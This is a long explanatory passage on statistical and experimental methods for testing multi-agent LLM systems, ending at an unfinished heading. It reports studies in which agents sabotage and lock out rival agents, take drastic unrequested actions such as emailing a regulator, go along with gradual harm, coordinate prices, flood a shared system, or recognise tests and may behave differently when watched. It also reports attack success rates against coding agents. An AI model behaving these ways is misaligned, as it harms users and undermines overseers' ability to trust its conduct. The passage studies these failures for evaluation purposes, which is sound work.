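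Alisch and colleagues built a more stable society. Its agents had personas, memories and three social platforms, but no assigned task. Of 37 measures of the society as a whole, 32 met the researchers' test for stability across the ten runs. In every run, the agents first wrote to many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance would explain, but the researchers found this in only one of the configurations they tested, and five runs were too few to detect it. A broad pattern may therefore appear in every run, while a subtler one may take ten runs to detect. Ten runs are still too few to measure a rare failure, since a failure that never appears in them could have a rate as high as 31%.

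*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each lasting 30 simulated days. Citing a review, it notes that nearly all earlier studies of this kind reported a single run. The number of runs often depends on what the agents cost. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports ten runs per task for a cheap rule-based model but only three for each language model.

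Very large simulations can vary much less between runs. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports that, across five runs, the share of agents holding each opinion had a standard deviation of at most 0.006% of its average. These runs used a small trained substitute in place of the language model, which removed the language model's randomness. An average over a billion agents also doesn't show what happens to a few individual agents.

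The other measurements come from single agents, and their individual results also vary more than their totals. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale for the total score across five repeats of 32 coding tests, but 16 of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an office task in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

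*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports more reassuring results from three repeats of 60 attacks on an agent. The overall success rate stayed fairly stable. The number of successful attacks was the same every time in 16 of 30 risk categories but changed in the other 14, so the repeats support the overall rate better than the rate in any one category.

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can also be wide. One of the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34% of tasks on a single try. It solved 53% at least once in five tries, but only 16% in all five.

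### Keeping the cost down

Running one ARIA scenario with the cheaper of its two models cost about $1.62 and took 8.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 59 runs would cost about $96 and take just over eight hours on one test device, and 299 runs would cost about $480 and take about 42 hours. Large simulations need more equipment. Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100 chips, high-end AI processors, to run their simulated society.

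**Shorter runs.** If the chair testers only want to count double orders, they don't need to simulate the desk purchase the next morning. They can also start every run from a saved state just before the stock check, although the measured rate then applies only to purchases that reach that state. Ending a run early can remove the behaviour being studied. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting only after seven consecutive hours of contact, so a six-hour run could not have contained a lasting pair. It would also have made the agents appear to talk to almost everyone, which they did only at the beginning.

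Fixing the stopping rule in advance keeps testers from stopping when the result looks interesting, which would distort it. Suppose the true failure rate is 12%, and testers run purchases until the first failure, then report one divided by the number of runs as the failure rate. Over many such tests, the reported rates will average about 29%, because an early failure produces a very high figure.

A rule chosen beforehand can save runs without this problem. Suppose the company will use the agents only if the testers can rule out a failure rate above 5%. The testers plan 59 runs, all of which have to be clean, so they can stop at the first failure. With a true rate of 12%, this takes about eight runs on average. But agents with a true failure rate of 1% would also fail this test 45% of the time. A plan of 93 runs that allows one failure rules out the same 5% and rejects those agents only 24%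 of the time.

To estimate the failure rate, testers can choose a number of failures, k, in advance and run the test until they reach it. If this takes n runs, the estimate (k − 1)/(n − 1) is correct on average. For example, if the fifth failure comes on run 41, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. They should also set a maximum number of runs, because reaching k could take weeks if failures are rare. If they reach the maximum first, they can report the number of failures and runs, and note that the rule allowed them to stop earlier.

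Five or ten pilot runs can reveal a broken timer, show what a run costs and give a first idea of how much the results vary. A cheaper model can find bugs in the simulation, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate of the real agents. Small pilots also give unreliable estimates of that rate. In one of Khurdi's tests, a model caused damage in 3 of 8 pilot runs but in only 1 of 16 later ones. If the testers change the configuration or the definition of failure after the pilot, they have to start counting again.

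*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of another risk, which is choosing the most impressive run after the fact. A report can show the worst of 50 transcripts as long as it also describes the other 49.

### Advice from agent-based modelling

Researchers who simulate crowds, epidemics and animal populations have faced this question for decades. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview of the field, notes that no formula gives the minimum number of runs for every model. The usual advice is to keep adding runs until the mean and variance of the results stabilize. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) describes a more formal version, in which the researcher compares groups of runs of different sizes and finds the smallest size at which chance differences between groups are small.

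Traditional models often take little enough computation to be run a very large number of times. *SPSC* (2019) describes a method that sets the number of runs after pilot runs. For a model of wolves and sheep, it gives 3,600 runs at the usual precision and more than 7 million for a relative error of 0.5%. Running a simulated town full of language models that many times would be too expensive.

In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) propose a common stopping rule. Researchers start with at least 30 runs and calculate the variance of each outcome divided by its mean. They then add one run at a time and stop once this ratio has changed by less than a set threshold for a set number of runs in a row. If there are several outcomes, they continue until every outcome meets this condition. Researchers choose the threshold in advance and report it with the final number of runs.

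Lofgren and colleagues also object to significance tests for simulations. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a low p-value may show only that the researchers did many runs. For language-model agents, the more common problem is too few runs, but the objection is still a good reason to report the size of a difference along with its p-value.

Their rule suits outcomes such as prices or the number of messages better than rare failures. If none of the first 30 runs fails, both the mean and the variance are zero, and the ratio is undefined. A tester who treated it as stable would stop testing, although the failure rate could still be nearly 12%. The rule can also lead testers to stop too early when some runs fail. After 12 failures in 100 runs, one more clean run lowers the estimated rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate looks settled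 even though the 95% interval still goes from 6% to 20%. For yes-or-no failures, testers should choose the number of runs based on how wide an interval they can accept. Thirty runs are a reasonable start for other outcomes.

### What to report

*ORAgentBench* (2026) is a good model for reporting a very small number of repeats. It gives the standard deviation of three runs as a description of those runs and does not turn it into a confidence interval.

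| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration and dates | Model versions, prompts, tools and starting state; runs made on 3–5 March |
| What counts as one run, and how each starts | One purchase request, from a fresh copy of the market |
| Definition of failure, and who or what applied it | Two paid invoices for one request, checked by a program; for an LLM judge, its error rates as well |
| Runs planned, started, finished and left out | 100 planned, 104 started, 4 stopped by a server fault before the first order |
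| Failures as a count, with an interval | 12 of 100 runs; exact 95% interval 6% to 20% |
| Stopping rule, and when the testers chose it | Fixed at 100 completed runs before the first one |
| Comparisons, including those that found nothing | Order numbers: 1 of 100 runs failed; two other changes made no clear difference |
| Events within runs, kept separate from the number of runs | 14 duplicate orders in 12 runs |
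| Cost and length of a run | Model calls, money and time, so that others can plan a repeat |

Runs that end in an error need particular care because leaving them out can greatly change the result. In one of Khurdi's tests, an agent caused damage in 10 of 16 runs, and nine of those ten also ended in an error. Excluding runs that ended in an error would have left one damaging run out of seven.

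## Testing whether the arrangement causes the failure

The chair company's testers know that 12 of 100 purchases ended in a double order, but the rate alone doesn't tell them what to repair. They suspect the missing order numbers. The cause could also be the model behind the agents or the wording of their instructions, and chance plays some part in every run. The testers can narrow this down in five steps:

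1. Repeat the configuration and sort failures by whether they happen always, sometimes or never.
2. Compare the group with the same agents working alone.
3. Change one feature of the arrangement and keep everything else.
4. Swap models, roles and harmless wording to see how much the rate moves anyway.
5. Save the state just before a failure and start many runs from there.

### Always, sometimes and never

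Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, sorted single-agent results this way. The data came from a public benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, email and databases. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% gave mixed results.

Three runs allow only a rough sorting. A model that fails a task 80% of the time will fail three runs in a row about half the time. The double purchase, which happens in 12% of runs, would be sorted under "never" in 68% of three-run tests.

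Lee treats failure in every run as a sign that the model can't do the task, and mixed results as a sign that it can but is unreliable. The first interpretation is often right, but an arrangement can also make a capable model fail every time. For example, a payment agent without permission to pay will always fail, whatever model it uses.

Khurana's data-processing agents show how much such settings can matter. The system required the agents to name functions in a fixed way. GPT-4o often ignored this rule, and 40% of its tasks on one benchmark crashed. It passed 26.7% of all tasks but 44.4% of those that didn't crash. The crashed tasks may have been harder, so following the rule might not have raised the pass rate that far. In another test, letting the agents revise their code five times instead of three raised the pass rate on hard tasks from 5% to 15%. Khurana also reports that 78% of tasks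 gave the same result in every repeat, but that figure includes tasks that failed every time. Testers should check that the model has the tools, permissions and attempts it needs before they blame it for a constant failure.

A failure that happens only sometimes can still be structural, like the double purchase. In Lee's data, every run of a task used the same instructions and tools, so these can't explain why one run failed and the next succeeded. But they could explain why an agent fails one run in three instead of one in thirty.

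Lee also looked for differences between the failed and successful runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's similarity to this list is

similarity = number of tools in both the run and the list / number of tools in either

An agent that uses five tools, three of which are on a list of four, scores 0.5, because three of the six distinct tools are both used and listed. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones, but there was no clear gap during the first half of the runs. A call to a tool outside the list raised by about 23 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be outside it.

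Lee concludes that agents fail because they gradually drift away from the usual tools. But the late gap would also appear if agents tried unusual tools to recover from a mistake they had already made. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could cause both the drift and the failure. The pattern is also fairly weak, since the successful runs were closer to the list in only about 60% of the combinations with mixed results.

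### Comparing the group with agents working alone

A larger group has more chances to fail even if interaction has no effect. If five agents each make an error in 4% of runs when they work alone, and their errors are independent, at least one will make an error in 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5% of runs.

The errors may not be independent. The rate is 4% if all five agents always err in the same runs, and 20% if no two ever err in the same run. A rate above 20% means that at least some agents err more often in the group than alone. A rate well below 18.5% is harder to interpret, because the agents may be catching one another's errors or may be making them in the same runs.

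The agents working alone need the same inputs, scope and budget as the group. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research report from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a comparison in which scope and budget differed. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens (units of text), and about half of its flaws were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

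Another common baseline is one agent that does the whole job. Comparing against it helps a company decide whether to use a group at all, but it is a poor test of interaction because several features change at once. The single agent sees all the information, has nobody to hand work to and is responsible for the whole result.

A group can also fail because its members receive the same input. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* isolates this effect by using the same prompts in both conditions. In this 2026 study, groups of nine agents sent requests to two resources. A group completed all eight of its jobs if at least six requests went to resource A and at least two to resource B. In one condition, all nine members of a group saw the same number, and each of the 24 groups had a different number. In the other, the researchers rearranged the prompts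 so that every member of a group saw a different number.

Agents running on one model, Sol, sent almost the same number of requests to A in both conditions (160 and 158 out of 216). When the members of a group saw the same number, they tended to act alike. In 17 groups, every agent chose A and the group completed six jobs. In each of the other seven, at most two agents chose A and the group completed two to four jobs. When the members saw different numbers, nine groups completed all eight jobs. A test of individual agents would have shown almost no difference between the conditions, because the effect came from which agents were grouped together. The result applies to this one set of 24 numbers, and other sets might produce a larger or smaller effect.

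### Changing one feature

An *ablation* removes or changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. In practice, changing one feature often changes something else too, so each kind of ablation needs an extra control.

| Feature | Change in the chairs example | What else may change | Extra control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The buyer agent no longer receives the seller agent's stock messages | The buyer agent has less to read | Neutral messages of the same length |
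| Permission | The payment agent can pay a supplier only once a day | Genuine second orders go unpaid | Runs with two genuine orders |
| Incentive | The seller agent's goal is to avoid returns instead of maximising sales | The wording and length of its instructions | A rewording that keeps the old goal |
| Shared model | The seller agent runs on a different model from the others | The new model may be a better seller | A group in which every agent runs on the new model |

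The last control matters because a mixed group can do better for two reasons. Suppose the double-purchase rate is 12% when every agent runs on model A, and 3% when the seller agent runs on model B. If the rate is also 3% when every agent runs on B, B may be better at this task. If it is 12%, the benefit seems to come from combining the models. The testers should also try B as the buyer and A as the seller, since the benefit may depend on which model has which role.

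Suppose the testers inject a fault that makes every stock check late, and 14 of 20 runs end in a double purchase. They then add an independent check, in which another agent, running on a different model, compares each invoice with the original purchase request before payment. In 20 new runs with the same fault, 5 end in a double purchase. The failure rate has fallen from 70% to 25%, a drop of 45 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 17 to 73 points.

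The interval excludes zero, so the check very probably reduces the failure rate, and the failure is structural in the sense used here. The size of the effect is much less certain. If the drop is 17 points, more than half of these purchases would still go wrong, while a drop near the upper end of the interval would prevent almost all of the failures.

The result also doesn't show why the check helps. The new agent compares invoices, but it also delays payment, which might give a late confirmation time to arrive. To separate these effects, the testers could add an agent that takes just as long and approves everything. If the failure rate stays near 70%, the delay doesn't explain the improvement.

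Testers need to be just as careful when an ablation seems to make no difference. If 13 of 20 runs had failed with the check, the failure rate would have dropped by 5 points. The interval would have run from a 24-point increase to a 34-point drop, so the testers couldn't have concluded that the check was useless.

### How much the rate moves anyway

Almost every ablation changes text that agents read, so testers should compare its effect with the effect of the harmless rewordings that Reid and colleagues suggest. If those rewordings alone make the double-purchase rate vary from 3% to 30%, a drop from 12% to 5% after an ablation is weak evidence that the ablation itself mattered.

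Swapping the models between roles helps show whether the model or the role is causing errors. Suppose the buyer agent runs on model A, the seller agent runs on model B, and most errors come from the buyer. If most errors come from the seller after the swap, model A is the likely cause. If they still come from the buyer, the cause is more likely to be the buyer's role or instructions.

Anthropic varied both the model and the instructions when it had groups of agents build a computer game over 12 hours. One version of the instructions told the agents in general terms to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and a third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The results depended heavily on the model and little on the instructions. In groups of 80 agents, those running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 code changes and completed few of them. Groups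 running on newer models completed most of theirs, in some cases largely because the agents avoided one another's files.

When testers vary two things at once, *variance decomposition* estimates how much each contributes. The results form a table with, for example, one row for each set of instructions and one column for each model. Each failure rate in the table is then split into four parts:

rate = overall average + effect of the row + effect of the column + remainder

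A row's effect is its average minus the overall average, and a column's effect is calculated the same way. Separately for rows and columns, the testers square the effects, add them up over all cells, and divide by the sum of the cells' squared differences from the overall average. This gives the share of the variation associated with each.

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on single agents, so its figures don't describe groups. It combined 15 agent programs (the software around the model), such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, with five models. The users' tasks were harmless, but an automated attacker gradually changed the files, tools or stored memories that the agent could see. The attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time. The model accounted for 73.6% of the variation in success rates across the 75 combinations, and the agent program for 25.2%.

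The roughly three-to-one split between the effects of model and program depends heavily on which models and programs were in the table. Attacks on agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 88% to 95% for the other four models. Recalculating from the published rates without Opus 4.8 gives the model a share of only about 13% and the program about 84%. Most of the program's share comes from Aider, which had by far the lowest attack success rate. Aider also completed the fewest harmless tasks, so some attacks on it may have failed because it couldn't get far enough to do damage.

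The percentages also describe differences among the 75 success rates, not whether a particular attack succeeds. If every combination faced the same number of scenarios, those differences account for only about a fifth of the variation between individual attacks. The rest comes from the scenarios and from chance, which this decomposition can't separate because it has no term for repeated runs. The chair testers could include one by running each of the six combinations of three models and two versions of the instructions 50 times. Differences between runs of the same combination would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

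### Branching from a saved state

Testers can find out when a failure becomes likely by restoring a failed run to a state shortly before the failure and continuing it many times. Repeating whole runs doesn't show this. Suppose they restore a run of a chair purchase to minute nine, one minute before the buyer agent's timer goes off, and 18 of 20 continuations end in a double purchase. The failure was already very likely by then, so they go back further. From the moment before the seller agent's first reply, only 4 of 20 continuations fail. Something between those two moments raised the failure rate from about 20% to about 90%.

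The log shows that the seller agent wrote "Checking stock for your order" and left out the words "Order confirmed". To check whether this reply made the difference, the testers can restore the state just after it and run 20 continuations with the original reply and 20 with "Order confirmed" added. All 40 share the same history up to that point, so a large difference between the two sets would be hard to explain by anything other than the added words.

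The testers chose the saved state because the run had failed, so a rate of 90% is weak evidence about purchases in general. They should also branch from the same point in successful runs to see how unusual the failed run was.

Lee proposes this kind of experiment to test whether drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. Each run would be copied when it is three-quarters complete. One copy would continue unchanged, and the other would receive a hint to use the usual tools or be forced to use them. If drift causes failure, the second copy should succeed more often. Lee hasn't run this experiment. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that have drifted furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but this estimate assumes that drift causes failure.

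### A team that stops checking

Three multi-agent studies from 2026 use parts of this procedure. All come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and most of the models they tested are Claude models.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine. The team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which couldn't write to one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, running each about 30 times in each configuration.

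In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In the other task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views and contain little misinformation, and again they couldn't meet both targets.

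| Model | Team's safety score compared with the single agent's: sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 14 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 15 points lower |

The configurations were assigned at random, so the largest gaps are good evidence that the arrangement affected safety. The size of the effect also depended on the model and the task. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so testers who tried only one model on one task could have reached very different conclusions depending on which they chose.

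The comparison can't show which part of the arrangement was responsible, because the team had more agents, divided work and restricted communication all at once. The researchers therefore changed one part of the team at a time. On the sepsis task, making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to edit any file, raised the safety score by an average of 26 points across the five models. Telling every programmer that they had this responsibility didn't close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work for safety. All three changes told agents to pay attention to safety, so the benefit probably came from giving one agent clear responsibility and not just from mentioning safety. The most reliable change combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. On the news task, a safety lead alone raised the score by only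 1.5 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a problem for another to fix. An LLM judge read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harmful, and tried to fix it. On average, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of the original gap.

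The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the arrangement has an effect. The researchers didn't control whether agents tested or fixed their programs, so the 84% is not a causal estimate, as they acknowledge. The judge also saw each run's final score before labelling the transcript. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the score could still have influenced which behaviours it labelled. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically clear. A more direct test would run every finished program on real patient records and show the results to a randomly chosen half of the teams. If teams fail mainly because nobody checks how the programs perform, the teams that see the results should produce safer programs.

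### A separate agent for each user

In the sepsis team, all the agents had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. It compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everyone, with teams in which each person has a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The study covers 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and configuration, and up to 100 for the group orders and bookings.

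| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team with messages | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
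| Group orders and bookings: one user's special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The coordinator did better in all four settings, but it had advantages unrelated to the number of agents. In the computing task, for example, it received every user's request at the start and was told to do its best for everyone, while each agent in a team began with only its own user's request. The gap could therefore come from missing information, narrower goals, poor communication or a combination of these.

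Comparing teams with and without messages comes closer to testing a single link. In the computing task, Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without them. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 69.5% with messages and 81.0% without them. Agents in the clinic could still share information through patients' notes, which may explain why they didn't need messages, but not why messages lowered their success rate. Because the same link can help one group and hurt another, testers shouldn't assume that an ablation result will carry over to a different task.

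Larger teams had more agents that did nothing. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. But the larger teams also had different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause. Some comparisons also lost many runs to errors at the model provider. In one test of a team leader with Sonnet 5, only 26 of 160 planned runs with eight users remained. If busier runs were more likely to hit an error, the remaining runs aren't a fair sample.

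The strongest evidence for a specific structural cause comes from the group orders and bookings. For example, one user might ask for only a side dish so that the others could spend more. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent this request. But when the agent ordered, the request was in the text it was working from in only 47% to 67% of these runs, depending on the model. The agent had not yet read the other messages.

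Paliskara and colleagues then reran 142 failed Opus 5 runs and 186 failed Sonnet 5 runs from the start, with and without changes.

| Change | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read all waiting messages before it orders | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Almost half of the Opus 5 failures succeeded when rerun with a designated leader, but about the same share succeeded when rerun unchanged, so these results don't show that the leader helped. Requiring the agent to read its messages raised the success rate by about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5, which is good evidence that ordering too early causes many of these failures. The rule also delays the order, which might help by giving more messages time to arrive. Adding the same delay without requiring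 the agent to read its messages would separate the two effects. The gains were measured only on runs that had already failed once and may be different for new orders.

### Conflicting goals, hidden facts and matching prices

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on the same machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. In many of the four-hour runs, the agents killed one another's processes, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own software. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

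These repeats show that the outcome depends strongly on the model, since every model had the same task. They don't show that the conflicting goals caused the sabotage, because Anthropic reports no runs with compatible goals. Two other conditions could also explain the sabotage: the agents didn't know about one another, and they had enough control over the machine to lock others out. Three sets of runs could test these explanations separately, one where all three agents use the same language, one where they know about one another from the start, and one where they can't change one another's accounts.

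An experiment on group decisions has a better control, a single agent given all the facts. In the group version, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. In 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. The single agent was right almost every time. The models could therefore solve the problem, so the groups failed because of how the facts were distributed or how the agents discussed them. To separate these two causes, Anthropic could give all four agents every fact and let them discuss and vote as before. The transcripts might also show whether agents kept their private facts to themselves or mentioned them and were ignored.

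Anthropic also removed a communication link in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10 to buy. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices exactly by watching a public list. But identical prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs can also end up at the same price by undercutting one another until there is almost no profit left. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far above 10 the prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't report the number of runs.

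Anthropic attributes other failures to the similarity of agents that share a model. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for their copy of a project. In another, agents competing for a limited system flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The explanation is plausible, but that count comes from a single run, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a group running on several models. Such a group might have flooded the system too, since every agent had a reason to ask often and no other way to coordinate. To learn whether similarity or the lack of a request limit matters more, testers could do repeated runs with one model, with several models, and with a limit on how often each agent can ask.

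## Checking whether a simulated failure matters for deployment

Suppose the chair company's testers set the simulated stock check to twelve minutes in every run because an employee remembers one that took that long. The buyer agent's timer goes off after ten minutes, so nearly every run ends in a double purchase. If the supplier's real checks usually take two minutes, this failure is a *simulation artefact*, a failure caused by a feature of the simulation that the real setting lacks. A thousand more runs would average out chance and narrow the confidence interval, but they would not bring the testers any closer to the real failure rate, because every run would use the same unrealistic stock check.

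Artefacts can also come from details that seem too trivial to record. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents' instructions described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, either in a paragraph or in a bullet list. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. Each version had 30 runs, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A researcher who used only the bullet list could have repeated the game hundreds of times and concluded that GPT-5.2 agents rarely cooperate. The same change made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

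### Code, measures and results

*Verification* means confirming that the code does what the testers intended. In the chairs simulation, the testers can confirm that a twelve-minute check takes twelve minutes on the simulated clock and that a cancelled order disappears from the order book. The simulation can pass verification even if no real supplier takes twelve minutes.

Testers also need to confirm that each metric measures what it is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that AI agents ran in the company's offices. Anthropic added an agent as chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper agent from handing out discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. Anyone who measured financial discipline by discounts alone would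 have recorded a large improvement.

*Validation* means checking a simulation's results against evidence from the setting it represents. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, use simulation researcher Robert Sargent's standard of operational validity, which requires results to be accurate enough for the simulation's purpose in the conditions where people will apply them. Rough stock-check times may be good enough if the chair company only wants to know whether order numbers help, but it needs the real times to budget for next year's duplicate orders. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies Sargent's framework to a simulation with language-model agents and adds checks on whether the agents behave coherently.

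Some researchers validate the agents and assume that this also validates the simulation. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns against this. For example, a buyer agent might write exactly like a purchasing clerk in a simulation where stock checks take six times as long as real ones.

### Features that can distort the result

| Possible distortion | In the chairs example | Check that could reveal it |
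|---|---|---|
| Tools that invite the behaviour | The buyer agent has three tools, and one is "resend order" | Use the real tool list, then rename the tool or add harmless alternatives |
| Unrealistic incentives | The seller agent's instructions threaten it with shutdown if sales fall | Repeat the runs with the real instructions |
| Missing human oversight | Nobody reads the order confirmations | Add someone who can answer questions and cancel orders |
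| Agents that recognise a test | The supplier's name is "Test Supplier 1" | Run the same scenario with and without the clue |
| Simplified partners | The stand-in seller agent agrees to everything | Replay real suppliers' messages, or have a person play the seller |
| Models since replaced | The tests used last year's model | Rerun the same scenarios on the current model |

Each of these can hide a failure as well as create one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents in scenarios that another model wrote and simulated. In the ordinary scenarios, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. A combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach triggered these steps. When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic,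 that combination disappeared and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

Greater realism had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had refused openly harmful requests, but it more often went along with harm that built up gradually as part of routine work. The cruder scenarios therefore overstated one model's problems and understated the other's.

Simplified partners are a particular concern when a language model plays a human. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people and, unlike people, changed how much it trusted others when told to. A simulated customer may therefore fall for a trick that a real one would notice. Simulated people can also be too alike. In a game where players choose a number from 11 to 20 and win a bonus for undercutting their opponent by exactly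 one, language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more and had a median of 17.

A newer model can also make a group's problem worse. In the sepsis tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams fell much further behind the single agent with Mythos Preview than with the older Opus 4.1.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or it may do whatever it thinks the testers want. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two ways to measure how often models suspect a test. Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested unprompted, which gives a minimum because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. They can also ask a model to tell tests from real use, which probably gives something close to a maximum.

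A model can recognise tests far more often when asked than it mentions them in its reasoning. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and other obvious features of the format. Yet in tests of harmful tendencies, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of samples. A search for suspicious remarks could therefore miss many cases, although a model that can recognise a test when asked may not have thought about it at the time.

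It is also hard to tell how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which covers single agents that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but the same gap would appear if the most blatant hazards were both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to avoid. *SayDo* reports that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

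Removing clues that a setting is simulated takes several attempts. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that look after a crew in a simulated habitat. Early agents noticed placeholder names and saw that the equipment readings were zero because the plant had never run. The researchers ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before each test and made every tool call advance the clock slightly. After the corrections, forms of the word "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes, and the agents in those three didn't claim to be in one. The absence of such claims still can't prove that the agents believed the habitat was real.

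One of these repairs could give agents a new clue that their environment is simulated. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents that treated their environment as simulated mostly did so because they noticed the clock advancing with each tool call. *Trilemma* counts these agents separately from those that suspect they are being evaluated. This distinction is useful because an agent may know that its clock is artificial and still take its task seriously.

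Ahlqvist and colleagues improved their scenarios by generating several versions of each step and asking a copy of the tested model which looked most like real use. They then showed the model pairs of complete transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test as the more realistic one in 26% of pairs, up from 10%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share rose from 2% to 7%. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test about half the time, so both models could still usually recognise the test.

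### A simulated vote and a real one

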